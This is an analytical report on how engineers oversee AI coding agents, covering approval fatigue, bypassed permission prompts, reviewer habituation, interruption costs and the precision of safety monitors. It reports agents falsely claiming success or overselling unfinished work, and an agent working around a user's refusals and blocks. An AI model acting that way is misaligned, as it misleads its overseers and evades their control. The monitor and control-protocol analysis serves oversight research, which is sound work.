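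The interview participants described more than one mechanism. One was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent repeatedly asked for similar ones. That could be habituation or a reasonable conclusion about what the requests were worth. Another approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something, which is an effect of workload. A third complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. This is an objection to the interruptions, and it doesn't show whether the participant still read the prompts.

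Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If these self-reports are accurate, engineers treat prompts much as the Philadelphia nurses treated bedside alarms, using context to estimate which ones are likely to matter.

Nearly half of the practitioners say they read requests carefully, and three-quarters say they look harder at risky ones. But in Anthropic's experiment, only about one tester in six stopped a clearly dangerous command, even early in a session. The groups differ, so this doesn't prove that the practitioners are wrong about themselves, but it suggests that self-reports overstate how much people catch. People can only look harder at a risky request after they notice that it is risky, and someone who skims may not notice.

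A survey of 203 coding-agent users by Wu and colleagues supports the same point. They asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review, from reading sensitive files to running destructive commands. For at least one type, 64% often did so. That figure makes the habit look more common than it is, because each person had seven chances to say yes. For any single type, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

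Even among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for everyone else was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance, so carelessness alone does not explain the approvals. Engineers can read code at their own pace, but requests to approve a command appear in the middle of other work. People who habitually inspected line-by-line changes were more careful with four of the seven action types, and Wu and colleagues suggest that previewing the changes gives them something concrete to check.

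Respondents who knew about the dangers did not check more closely either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved requests without close review, against 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This counts against the idea that engineers adjust their checking to the risk, since people who know of more incidents should expect more bad requests. But some may have shifted their attention from the requests to the agent's output, which 57% of all respondents said they watch, stepping in when necessary.

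None of this establishes that engineers check less carefully as a session goes on. Wu and colleagues include among their hypotheses for future work that developers review requests less closely as the number of requests grows. Their survey could not test this because it asked about typical habits in the past month.

### When engineers switch the requests off

Many engineers have switched off at least some of the requests. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules so broad that Anthropic considers them practically equivalent. It is unclear from the wording whether these last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules.

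Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

These figures cover very different decisions. Choosing "don't ask again" for the command that runs a project's tests is a small rationalisation, like a plant team removing a useless alarm, whereas bypassing every prompt is like switching off the alarm panel. Anthropic's 62% combines the two, so it is a poor estimate of how many people have stopped checking.

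Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes less careful checking to fatigue, saying that people stop paying close attention after a lot of clicking. Usage data from Anthropic's earlier autonomy study complicate that explanation. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of steps instead of 5%, The Decoder reports. Fatigue alone should have made them interrupt less. The data fit a change of strategy better, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for signs that the work is going wrong.

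That strategy works for mistakes that a person can foresee or undo, but not when a single command does lasting damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents destroying or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Of the reports that gave enough detail about recovery, 40% described damage that nobody could fully repair.

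Failures of user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. The more common problem, found in 80 reports, was that the user had allowed all actions without prompting. In 31, the agent did ask, but the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. Some reports had both problems.

But Zhong and colleagues have no category for users who approved an informative prompt without reading it, which is the failure that alarm fatigue would predict. People who post about their lost files may not mention that they clicked "approve". A user who refuses a dangerous command has nothing to report, so the collection can't show how often approval prompts work. The reports are still good evidence that too many requests can lead to harm after the requests have stopped. A study that measured only how people respond to the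 prompts they still answer would miss the 80 reports in which no prompt appeared.

### Reviewers who approve more as they gain experience

Anthropic's experiment covered single sessions. Detecting a slow loss of attention over months would require a longer record, which code review provides. When an agent finishes work on a shared project, it can submit a pull request, a proposed change that a human reviewer approves, sends back or comments on.

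*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews that 400 people wrote on open-source projects over seven months of 2025. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The researchers ordered the reviews by the reviewer's experience and divided them into ten groups. From the first group to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

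Comparing the first and last deciles gives the largest rise in approval. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis of the same data, confirms the rise but puts its size at a quarter of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call small. Even in the last decile, reviewers withheld approval more often than they gave it.

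Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew. Their main argument is that the reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have approved more but still inspected the code as thoroughly.

But the number of comments doesn't measure how carefully someone reviewed the code, because a reviewer who reads every line of a good pull request may find nothing to comment on. If the agents' code improved, the same reviewers would approve more and comment less, as Yu and colleagues observed, even if they checked just as carefully. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, and that all four of the main agents received updates during the period.

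They checked several other explanations. The typical pull request did not get smaller, so reviewers weren't getting easier work in that sense. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects was flat or falling, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. These checks can't separate habituation from better agents, since both would raise approval only for agents' code.

The most relevant check compared the effects of a reviewer's experience and the calendar date on approval. If agents had improved for everyone at once, approval should have risen with the date. Instead, it rose with experience for 65% of the reviewers for whom the researchers could fit a model, and with the date for 46%. This is evidence against a general improvement in the agents, but it is not decisive. Each reviewer's experience grows as the months pass, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, the two effects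 are hard to separate.

It also doesn't rule out justified trust, which grows with experience too. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers and found that 64.9% start with less trust in an AI-written pull request than in a human one, while only 10.9% start with more. A reviewer who starts out too suspicious and then sees good work should approve more. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer tasks, in which case the code they received would have improved with their experience.

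Workload may have played a part, but the evidence for it is thin. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time must be waiting, which fits a growing backlog. But if tired reviewers were clearing a queue, one would expect the reviews that took longer to end in approval more often, and they did not clearly do so.

So the study is good evidence that as reviewers gain experience, they treat agents' code differently, but only weak evidence that they check it less carefully. Habituation and earned trust predict nearly the same pattern of approvals and comments. Only habituation, in which reviewers stop looking, predicts that the pull requests they approved late should contain more defects than the ones they approved early, and Yu and colleagues had no data on defects.

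## What does a justified interruption cost?

An engineer who gets only a few requests, all of them worthwhile, still spends time handling each one and then resuming the interrupted work. Alarm standards leave out the resumption time. In IEC 62682, the work of handling an alarm ends with the response, because the operator then goes back to running the same plant. The limits for steady running leave operators time for other duties, but they are based only on the time spent on alarms, as if operators could resume those duties without delay. An engineer's other duty may be a half-finished chain of reasoning about a different program, which takes time to pick up again.

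### The parts of an interruption

Suppose an engineer is tracing a bug through three files when an agent working on something else asks which of two database fields to use. The engineer takes five seconds to notice the notification, 15 more to finish a line and switch windows, and 40 to read and answer the question. Finding their place in the trace takes another two minutes.

The question took three minutes of the engineer's time. Less than a quarter of that was handling time, the part measured by the refinery figure of 49 seconds per alarm. The agent's session log would show a wait of one minute, because the wait ends when the engineer answers. The log misses the largest part, resumption time, because the engineer spends it in another window after the agent has gone back to work.

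### Why it takes time to pick up a task again

The leading explanation comes from *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002). They define a goal as a mental representation of an intention, such as "check whether this function can return an empty list". Altmann and Trafton argue that goals are ordinary memories, which fade and get confused with one another. At any moment, the most active goal in memory directs what a person does. Many earlier theories assumed instead that people store their goals in a stack, so that the previous goal is always on top when they finish the current one.

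Their model has three constraints. Old goals fade gradually and interfere with newer ones, so a goal has to be more active than the old ones to guide what a person does. Strengthening a new goal enough takes time. And a person can retrieve a suspended goal only with a cue, something associated with the goal that was present when they left the task and is there again when they return. For the engineer tracing a bug, the cue might be a highlighted line, which they lose if the agent's question covers it or the editor has scrolled.

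*Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) tested this with 96 students playing a planning game in which they sent tanks with limited fuel and munitions to targets. A computer interrupted them ten times in each 20-minute block with a radar task lasting 30 to 45 seconds. The students took 3.8 seconds to make their first move after an interruption, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between moves.

A warning appeared two, four, six or eight seconds before each interruption. During the warning, some students could still see the game and others saw a blank screen. With eight seconds of warning, those who could see the game resumed faster. With two or four seconds, seeing the game made no difference, perhaps because finding and memorising a cue takes longer than that. This finding is shaky because the effect was only marginal when the researchers analysed all four warning times together. But Hodgetts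 and Jones (2006) found the same pattern with a different puzzle. People resumed faster when they had a chance to prepare, and more slowly when the visual cues changed during the break.

*The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) found that people also take longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. This suggests that an engineer should resume work faster after an approval that needs a glance than after a design question that needs five minutes of thought, even without counting the time spent handling each one.

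### Seconds in the laboratory, minutes at work

An extra two seconds per interruption would hardly matter to an engineer. Field studies give far larger figures, though they measure something broader.

In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 recorded sessions of 85 programmers, counting a new session after any break of 15 minutes or more. They measured the "edit lag", the time from returning to the code to making the first change. Among sessions that included any editing, the lag was under a minute in only 10% and over 30 minutes in about 30%.

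For 12 of the programmers, the recordings also showed where in the code they went. They made their first change without looking at other parts of the program in 7.5% of sessions. They started editing within a minute 35% of the time when they continued with the last piece of code they had edited, compared with 16% when they visited other places first.

Edit lag overstates how long it takes to recover from an interruption. Parnin and Rugaber did not know why any of the breaks happened, and some may have been lunch or a search for documentation. They suspect that the lags over half an hour were often debugging, which is work rather than recovery. They also had no measure of how long the same people go without an edit when nobody disturbs them. The recordings do show that programmers who return to a task usually look around before they type, as one would expect if they need cues to remember what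 they were doing.

Desktop alerts are a closer match to an agent's request. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007), in *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, logged the computer activity of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks, including every email and instant-message alert. People switched to the alerting program within 15 seconds of 41% of email alerts and 71% of instant-message alerts.

After switching to an email, people took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any program they had left, and about 16 minutes more to get back to focused work. After switching to a message, they took an average of eight minutes to return to a program and another 11 or 12 to get back to focused work. In 27% of cases, people had not resumed the suspended work after two hours.

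This does not show that each alert causes 25 minutes of lost work. A few very long absences pull the averages up, and the spread in resumption times was larger than the average. The study did not include a comparison with periods without alerts, and everyone interviewed said they habitually checked their email anyway. People also spent much of the time on things the alert did not require. Once in their email, they opened and wrote other messages at about seven times their usual rate.

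This "chain of diversion", as Iqbal and Horvitz call it, is probably the most useful finding for agents. Answering an approval prompt may take ten seconds, but an engineer who has already stopped working may go on to look at other messages too. People also returned sooner to windows that had stayed mostly visible than to those covered by other windows, which is consistent with the laboratory work on cues.

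### Faster work under more stress

Interrupted people took less time over their work in *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), although the effects described above suggest they should take longer. The 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a human resources manager answering a set of 12 emails. In two of three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with a question about every two minutes.

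Participants needed 22.8 minutes to finish the task without interruptions and 20.3 to 20.6 minutes with them, not counting the time spent on the questions. They made no more errors when interrupted and were just as polite. But on 20-point scales their stress rose from 6.9 to more than 9 and their frustration from 4.7 to about 6.5, and they reported more time pressure and effort.

Mark and colleagues suggest that people who expect interruptions speed up to make up for lost time. Participants may also have saved time by writing less, as their emails were shorter when the questions were on the same topic. The work was also easy to interrupt, because each email is a small task that leaves little to remember once it is sent, unlike a bug that spans three files. Each round lasted only about 20 minutes, so we don't know whether participants could have kept up the pace for a day.

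The speed-up makes the effect of requests on engineers hard to measure. Altmann and Trafton point out that people can compensate between interruptions, which hides the delay in any measure of the whole task. An engineering team could therefore add requests, see no change in output, and conclude that the requests did no harm, even though its engineers were working under more strain.

In the experiment, questions about human resources, the subject of the task, disrupted people as much as questions about hot dogs for the company party. An agent's question may therefore disrupt an engineer even when it concerns the project they have open.

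### Why the moment matters

A person halfway through a step may be holding a plan, a few variable names and an untested suspicion in memory, none of it written down, while someone who has just finished a step has little to remember. If the memory account is right, interruptions should therefore be least disruptive at task boundaries. Iqbal and Horvitz cite earlier experiments in which people took longer to resume a task if they were interrupted when their mental workload was high.

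People seem to know this. When the office workers did not react to an email alert at once, they finished paragraphs at a higher rate than usual before switching. Yet they took 15 minutes 50 seconds to resume their work after a delayed switch to email and 16 minutes 33 seconds after an immediate one, a difference that could be chance. The difference for instant messages could also be chance. This suggests that leaving a task at a well-chosen moment does not guarantee a quick return. It doesn't refute the prediction, since people who chose their own moment may have then spent longer on email.

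### AI assistants that interrupt programmers

Researchers have recently tested timing with AI programming assistants that offer help unasked. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, put one into a commercial code editor, where 15 professional developers used it in their own work for five days. It offered suggestions about code quality at three moments:

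| When the assistant stepped in | Times | Developer looked at the suggestion | Developer dismissed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit (saving a finished change to the project's history) | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After an unclear instruction to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer had declined an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

Commits are natural boundaries, so the result fits the prediction. But the offers differed in more than timing. After a commit, the assistant offered to review finished work, while after a declined edit it offered more help to a developer who had just refused it. One participant compared the offer after a declined edit to advertising, and developers might have dismissed it whenever it came.

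Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took 45 seconds to respond to an unprompted suggestion from the assistant, and 101 seconds when they had started the conversation themselves. These times run from seeing the code to accepting or copying it, so they cover part of the handling time but not the return to work. Developers who ask for help may also have harder problems, which could explain some of the difference.

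In an earlier experiment that measured disruption directly, Pu, Xia and colleagues (*Assistance or Disruption?*, 2025) had 18 computer science students write small programs with three versions of an assistant. The first answered only when asked. The second also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative. The third did the same but used a cursor to show where it was working.

The students took 35 seconds to read and absorb each response from the assistant that waited for them, and 19 or 20 seconds with the two that did not. But they rated the disruption at 1.6 out of 7 for the assistant that waited, and at 4.6 and 3.8 for the other two, a difference between those two that could be chance. Despite the seconds saved on each response, average completion times did not differ significantly between the three versions.

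The researchers classed 12% of the assistant's 398 interventions as disruptive, or about one per task. The students used 53% of the interventions and ignored or missed the rest. Interventions at task boundaries, such as just after a student had run the program, again worked best overall. Comments on each completed block of code were an exception. Students ignored about half of them, and many of the comments only acknowledged the block and offered more help.

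Students who paused for a long time were usually thinking hard about a design or a problem, although the designers had expected a student who stopped typing to have attention to spare. Software that holds an agent's questions until an engineer stops typing could therefore deliver them at the worst time.

These assistants commented on code that the person was already working on, and people could ignore the comments without consequence. A request from an agent may be about other work and can leave the agent stuck until someone answers. The experiments are better evidence about when to interrupt than about how much attention a request takes.

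### The engineer who is waiting anyway

When an engineer has given an agent a task and is watching it work, a question from the agent takes up little more than the time needed to handle it. The engineer is already thinking about the task the question concerns and has no other work to resume afterward.

Many people don't keep watching, though. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied short waits for agents in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Sixteen employees of a large technology company made short videos or small web tools with an agent. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds, and participants left the agent's browser tab in 26 of 56 waits. They answered their manager, shopped for a gift or looked at lunch menus.

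Leaving the agent for a side task gave them two things to track, because the agent might finish, stall or ask something at any time. Six said they had to break off the side task to check on the agent, and one said that "your vigilance is everywhere". Someone who starts answering a manager's message and returns after a minute to an agent's question has to recover the agent's context first, and later the message's.

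Staying to watch an agent also takes time. In earlier interviews with 12 daily users of agents, ten said they often watched the agent for mistakes, but many felt this was wasted time. A request may cause almost no disruption when it arrives only because the engineer has already spent several minutes watching.

Filling idle time can still add to mental demand. Pu and colleagues also tested a side panel that showed the agent's decisions and suggested ideas during the wait. With the panel, participants left the tab in only 7 of 63 waits and felt much less scattered, but their median rating of mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 out of 7.

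### The engineer with several agents

Running agents in parallel fills the waiting time with more supervision. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 Microsoft developers who did this regularly, most often with three sessions at once. One developer who ran five or six at a time was almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent.

That is closer to an operator's job than anything else in software, because answering has become the main work. But an operator's alarms all come from one plant, while the developer's sessions may involve unrelated tasks, and each switch means recalling what that agent was told and has done since. One developer returned to a session and couldn't remember the original instruction. Developers who split their attention this way lose time resuming the agents' tasks as well as their own.

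They cope partly by writing things down. Half of those interviewed kept text files of decisions and results for their sessions. Programmers did much the same before agents existed, according to a survey of 371 of them in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010).

In a second group of 16 developers, 14 found switching between sessions mentally taxing and 11 said they had missed changes in an agent's status. The interviewed developers most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the events that most need an answer. So the noticing stage, which takes seconds with one agent, can become the longest part of the interruption. This delay mostly takes up the agent's time rather than the engineer's attention, but the engineer then returns to a session that is no longer fresh in their mind.

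Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which tasks can run in parallel, keeps a log of each session and shows on one screen which agent needs attention. In 20-minute trials, 16 developers completed 63% more tasks per minute with it and ran 3.3 agents at their peak instead of 2.3. They reported less switching and less effort in tracking agents, but did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The trials didn't require them to review the code, so the higher speed doesn't show that they could judge the agents' work any better.

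### Nine times longer between interruptions

Agents stop less often with automatic approval. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that, across all use of Claude Code, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Even if the true figure were half that, each agent would make far fewer requests.

Engineers may not get nine times as long to concentrate, because they may run several agents at once. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the robotics company Nuro who usually has three or four sessions open in auto mode. Suppose an agent used to stop every two minutes and now stops every 18. An engineer who goes from one agent to four will get a request every four and a half minutes on average, so the time between requests only slightly more than doubles.

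Some of the extra working time may also fall at times when nobody is there to interrupt. The same engineer started an agent at ten in the evening, and it ran until five in the morning. A run like that lengthens the average interval without giving anyone more time to think.

Vorwerck doesn't give the underlying times or define an interruption, and the figure doesn't measure how long people take to answer or to resume their own work. The remaining requests may well be harder, since auto mode handles the routine approvals. They also reach an engineer who has been away from the agent's work for longer and has more of it to reconstruct. The attention spent on requests could therefore fall by much less than the number of requests.

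## When do requests cost more attention than they save?

A request saves attention when the answer prevents more work than the request causes. No study has measured both amounts for real engineers, so the estimates below combine measured numbers with assumed ones, which are marked "assumed". The results are predictions that a team could test with its own figures.

### How many requests fit into ten minutes

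The control-room formula, which gave about ten alarms at 49 seconds each, also works for requests:

requests in ten minutes = 480 ÷ seconds per request

A person should be busy at most 80% of the time, or 480 seconds in ten minutes. In the earlier example, a question about two database fields took an engineer three minutes, including the time to get back into the interrupted task. At 180 seconds per request, the limit is 2.7, so this engineer can handle at most two requests in ten minutes. Ten requests would take half an hour.

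Even the lower limit leaves no time for the engineer's own work. If we assume an engineer wants to spend half the day on that work, they have 180 seconds left in every ten minutes before reaching the 80% ceiling, which is enough for one request.

Wink's shadow test gives a rough idea of how often an agent might need attention. In the 711 trajectories that Nanda and colleagues left uncorrected, Wink raised about 719 flags, or roughly one per trajectory.

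Suppose a monitor turned every flag into a request, and a trajectory lasted 20 minutes. One agent would ask once every 20 minutes, a rate that would not be a burden. Five agents would make 2.5 requests in ten minutes, just under the limit, and six would exceed it. Twenty agents would average ten requests in ten minutes. If the requests came at random, about 40% of ten-minute periods would contain more than ten, which is the usual definition of an alarm flood.

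This probably overstates the rate, because an uncorrected agent stuck in a loop can collect several flags for one problem, while an agent that stopped at the first flag would ask only once.

When agents wait for their answers, the backlog can't grow beyond the number of agents, even when the engineer is overloaded. If recalling an agent's task takes as long as returning to one's own, each request still takes three minutes of the engineer's time. An engineer who did nothing but answer twenty agents would then need an hour to answer each one once. Each agent would work for 20 minutes of that hour and spend the other 40 waiting or getting its answer. Eight agents are enough to keep the engineer fully occupied, so the other twelve add pressure to answer faster but almost no finished work.

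### When a request pays for itself

A request is worth its cost if

precision × chance of a correct response > total cost ÷ time saved

The total cost is handling time plus resumption time, and the time saved is the work that a correct response prevents.

The database question from earlier takes three minutes. If we assume that half of such questions need the engineer, that the engineer answers correctly 90% of the time, and that a correct answer prevents 30 minutes of repairs, the left side is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the right side is 3 ÷ 30 = 0.1. The question is well worth asking, because it saves an average of 13.5 minutes of repairs.

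Suppose an agent asks whether to follow a naming convention that the project's instructions already describe. Assume that one such question in five needs an answer, that the engineer answers correctly 80% of the time, and that a correct answer prevents ten minutes of work. The left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.3, so the question takes more time than it saves. It takes three minutes and saves 1.6 on average. An engineer who was already watching the agent might answer in 40 seconds and have no other task to resume, in which case the question would save more time than it takes.

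The time a request saves depends on what would have happened without it. Only the engineer knows which database field is right, but if the agent had forgotten an instruction, a nudge might have fixed the problem without taking any of the engineer's time. If we assume that nudges work in 80% of such cases, a request would save an average of six minutes instead of 30. The right side would rise to 0.5, and a request otherwise identical to the database question would no longer save more attention than it takes.

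The agent also has to follow the engineer's correct response. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals the agent carried on with another approach, and that it was unclear whether the agent still respected the boundary. If an agent gets around a refusal, the request has used the engineer's attention without preventing anything.

Minutes are a poor unit for some losses, such as a deleted customer database. The risk of a large enough loss can justify almost any request, but only if the engineer has a reasonable chance of catching the problem.

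### Rare dangers and false alarms

Wink detects common problems. Its classifiers flagged 29% of trajectories, and Nanda and colleagues could require at least 80% precision. Dangerous actions are much rarer, so detecting them with the same precision is far harder.

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, 100,000 actions would include 100 dangerous ones. At those error rates, the model would block 83 of them and about 400 harmless actions, so about 17% of the blocked actions would be dangerous.

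The review starts with a fast filter that errs on the side of blocking, and a slower check then reasons about the actions the filter flags. On its own, the filter blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. The table shows what an engineer would face if each flag became a request, still assuming that one action in 1,000 is dangerous.

| What the engineer has to judge | Requests per 100,000 actions | Precision | Dangerous actions never shown |
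|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 100,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Actions flagged by the fast filter | About 8,600 | 1.1% | 7 |
| Actions flagged by both stages | About 480 | 17% | 17 |

The slower check removes about 8,100 requests but lets an additional ten dangerous actions through unseen. That is a good trade if the engineer would have approved most of the 8,600 requests without reading them.

Claude Code sends these flags back to the agent as blocks, and the agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry. The engineer gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

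For a developer who did turn every block into a three-minute request, the value formula gives how much damage a dangerous action would have to cause before asking saved more time than it took. That threshold is about 20 minutes if the engineer catches 90% of the dangerous actions shown (assumed), and more than two hours at the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured in its experiment with paid testers. Asking about every action raises the threshold to 20 hours at the same 13.6% catch rate, even if each prompt takes only ten seconds (assumed).

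Catching more dangerous actions hardly changes the precision. Auto mode later blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers, and its precision would be 18% if the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

The base rate is the least reliable number in this calculation because it varies so much between datasets. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used language-model judges to look for severe misbehaviour in 8,600 coding transcripts. In the public SWE-chat collection, agents oversold their work in 1.8% of sessions, for example by declaring an unfinished task done. In the internal traffic of Transluce, which ran the study, the rate was 0.1%. Suppose a monitor caught 80% of such sessions and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. Its precision would be 42% on the public sessions and 4% at Transluce.

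The assumed rate of one dangerous action in 1,000 may be too high for some companies. Auto-review, a similar check for the coding agent Codex, approved 99.93% of all actions in internal use at OpenAI. It therefore refused 70 of every 100,000 actions, fewer than the 100 that would be dangerous at the assumed rate. But OpenAI compared Auto-review with requests that users had approved, so the figure may leave out dangerous actions that users had refused.

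### A false-alarm rate that drifts

Engineers can set a monitor's threshold to keep false alarms within a budget, but the threshold is reliable only for the agent they tested. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) show how quickly it can become unreliable, using a monitor that watches an agent operate ordinary desktop programs. They wanted an outside check because the agent judged its own work poorly. It claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures and never used its tool for reporting a failure.

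At each step CURA combines six signals into a score, *S*. The signals include how much text the agent produces, how unexpected the next screen is, and whether its reasoning contains phrases such as "not working". CURA then updates a running total, *W*:

new *W* = the larger of 0 and (old *W* + *S* − 0.5)

The effect of one odd step on the total fades, but a long series of them pushes the total over a threshold and sets off the alarm. Kumar and colleagues chose the threshold from successful runs so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of such runs would raise a false alarm.

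On the original agent, CURA raised a false alarm in 19 of 290 successful runs (6.6%) and caught 30 of the 71 failures, typically 31 steps before the end of the run. This means 61% of the runs it flagged were failures. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger model for planning and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled.

Assuming the same mix of successes and failures and the same share of failures caught, tripling the false alarms would cut precision from 61% to 34%. A stronger model should also fail less often, and if it halved the number of failures (also an assumption), precision would fall to 19%. Even with the monitor unchanged, an engineer who had learned to take its alarms seriously would then find about four in five of them false.

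The tripling is uncertain because the stronger planner seems to have run mainly on tasks the original agent had failed, and hard tasks may produce odd-looking runs even when the agent succeeds. The recommendation to recalibrate for each new model is still sound, but it can be a frequent chore for teams whose agents change models several times a year.

### How one extra question can cancel a saving

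A few requests can cancel the time that even a helpful monitor saves. In Meta's A/B test, Wink reduced engineer interventions by 4.2% per session. Suppose a session would otherwise contain two five-minute corrections. Wink would then save 4.2% of ten minutes, or about 25 seconds. One extra three-minute request per session would take about seven times as long as Wink saved, so even one such request every seven sessions would cancel the saving.

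Two corrections per session may be too low an estimate. Anthropic counted 3.3 interventions per session among its own staff in December 2025. If each took five minutes, Wink would save 42 seconds per session, still far less than the three minutes one request takes. The uncertainty in the 4.2% figure matters as much as the number of corrections. Its p-value of 0.014 implies a 95% range of roughly 1% to 7.5%, or 5 to 45 seconds saved per session with two corrections.

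Wink's side effect probably did not cancel its saving. Nanda and colleagues saw nudges lead to extra questions in cases of specification drift, which made up 29% of the trajectories with a nudge. If a session is one trajectory, 29% of all trajectories get a nudge, and each one nudged for drift leads to one three-minute question, then about 8% of sessions would contain an extra question, adding an average of 15 seconds per session. That is more than half of the saving but not all of it, and the real figure would be lower because many of those nudges would lead to no question.

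A system that prevented half of the corrections would save five minutes per session, enough to make up for one such request. Wink has little margin because it saves engineers little time.

### When time improves and checking stops

These calculations assume that engineers read every request properly, but they may save time by not doing so. Suppose an engineer gets 40 approval prompts a day and spends 30 seconds reading each one, for a total of 20 minutes. A few months later, the engineer clicks "approve" after three seconds, and the daily total falls to two minutes. A team that tracked only time per request would record a tenfold improvement, even though the engineer had stopped reading the prompts properly.

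The loss would take a while to show, because reading prompts carefully and clicking by reflex lead to the same result until a dangerous prompt appears. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, this engineer sees one about every 25 working days.

Clicking can even be the better choice if only time counts. It saves 18 minutes a day, or 7.5 hours per dangerous command. Suppose careful reading catches 90% of those commands (assumed) and clicking catches 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Clicking then saves time overall unless each dangerous command that gets through creates more than about ten hours of work. That might be acceptable for a private test project. It's a terrible choice when the command can reach a company's production systems, especially as the person who clicks may not be the one who has to repair the damage.

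Repeated approvals are therefore a poor guide to what engineers want. Salerno and colleagues warn that they may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with work, rather than growing trust. Software that learns its permission rules from past approvals could be learning from decisions that engineers made with little thought.

Anthropic found that users reject plans far more often than permission prompts. So if users spend less time on permission prompts, they could be approving them without reading, while less time spent on plans more likely means that the plans have become easier to judge.

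### A simulated reviewer who tires

If each request makes the reviewer a little less careful, asking too often could let more dangerous actions through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing packages, deleting folders and deploying software. Turan labelled each action by hand as safe, needing approval or forbidden.

A guard program gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100. It lets actions below a threshold go ahead and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. Turan first assumed a perfect reviewer and counted letting a forbidden action through as 50 times as bad as making a needless request. Under these assumptions, the best policy was to ask about almost everything.

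The simulation replaces the perfect reviewer with one whose reliability falls with the number of requests:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *r* is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, *ℓ* is the number of requests so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

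| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, safety is highest when the guard escalates some actions to the reviewer but not all. The guard lets too many dangerous actions through when it escalates too few, but if it escalates too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time many of the dangerous actions arrive.

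Turan says this shape follows from the assumption that fatigue lowers reliability. If reliability never fell, an extra request could only help. Nobody has fitted the formula to real people, so the simulation shows only what this kind of fatigue would do if engineers had it.

The least realistic assumption in Turan's simulation is that fresh reviewers make no mistakes, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers do make mistakes when fresh, and treats the simulated failure rates as lower bounds.

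With the catch rates from that experiment, there can still be a peak, but it is much lower. Suppose the catch rate falls steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts and then stays there. If a guard asked about all 100 actions in a session, the reviewer would catch 8% of the dangerous ones. If it asked only about the riskiest 20, and we assume those include 80% of the dangerous actions, the reviewer would catch nearly 12% of the total. Asking less would be safer, but almost nine in ten dangerous actions would still get through. With such a reviewer, choosing the best number of requests matters less than finding out why the reviewer misses most dangerous actions even in the early prompts.

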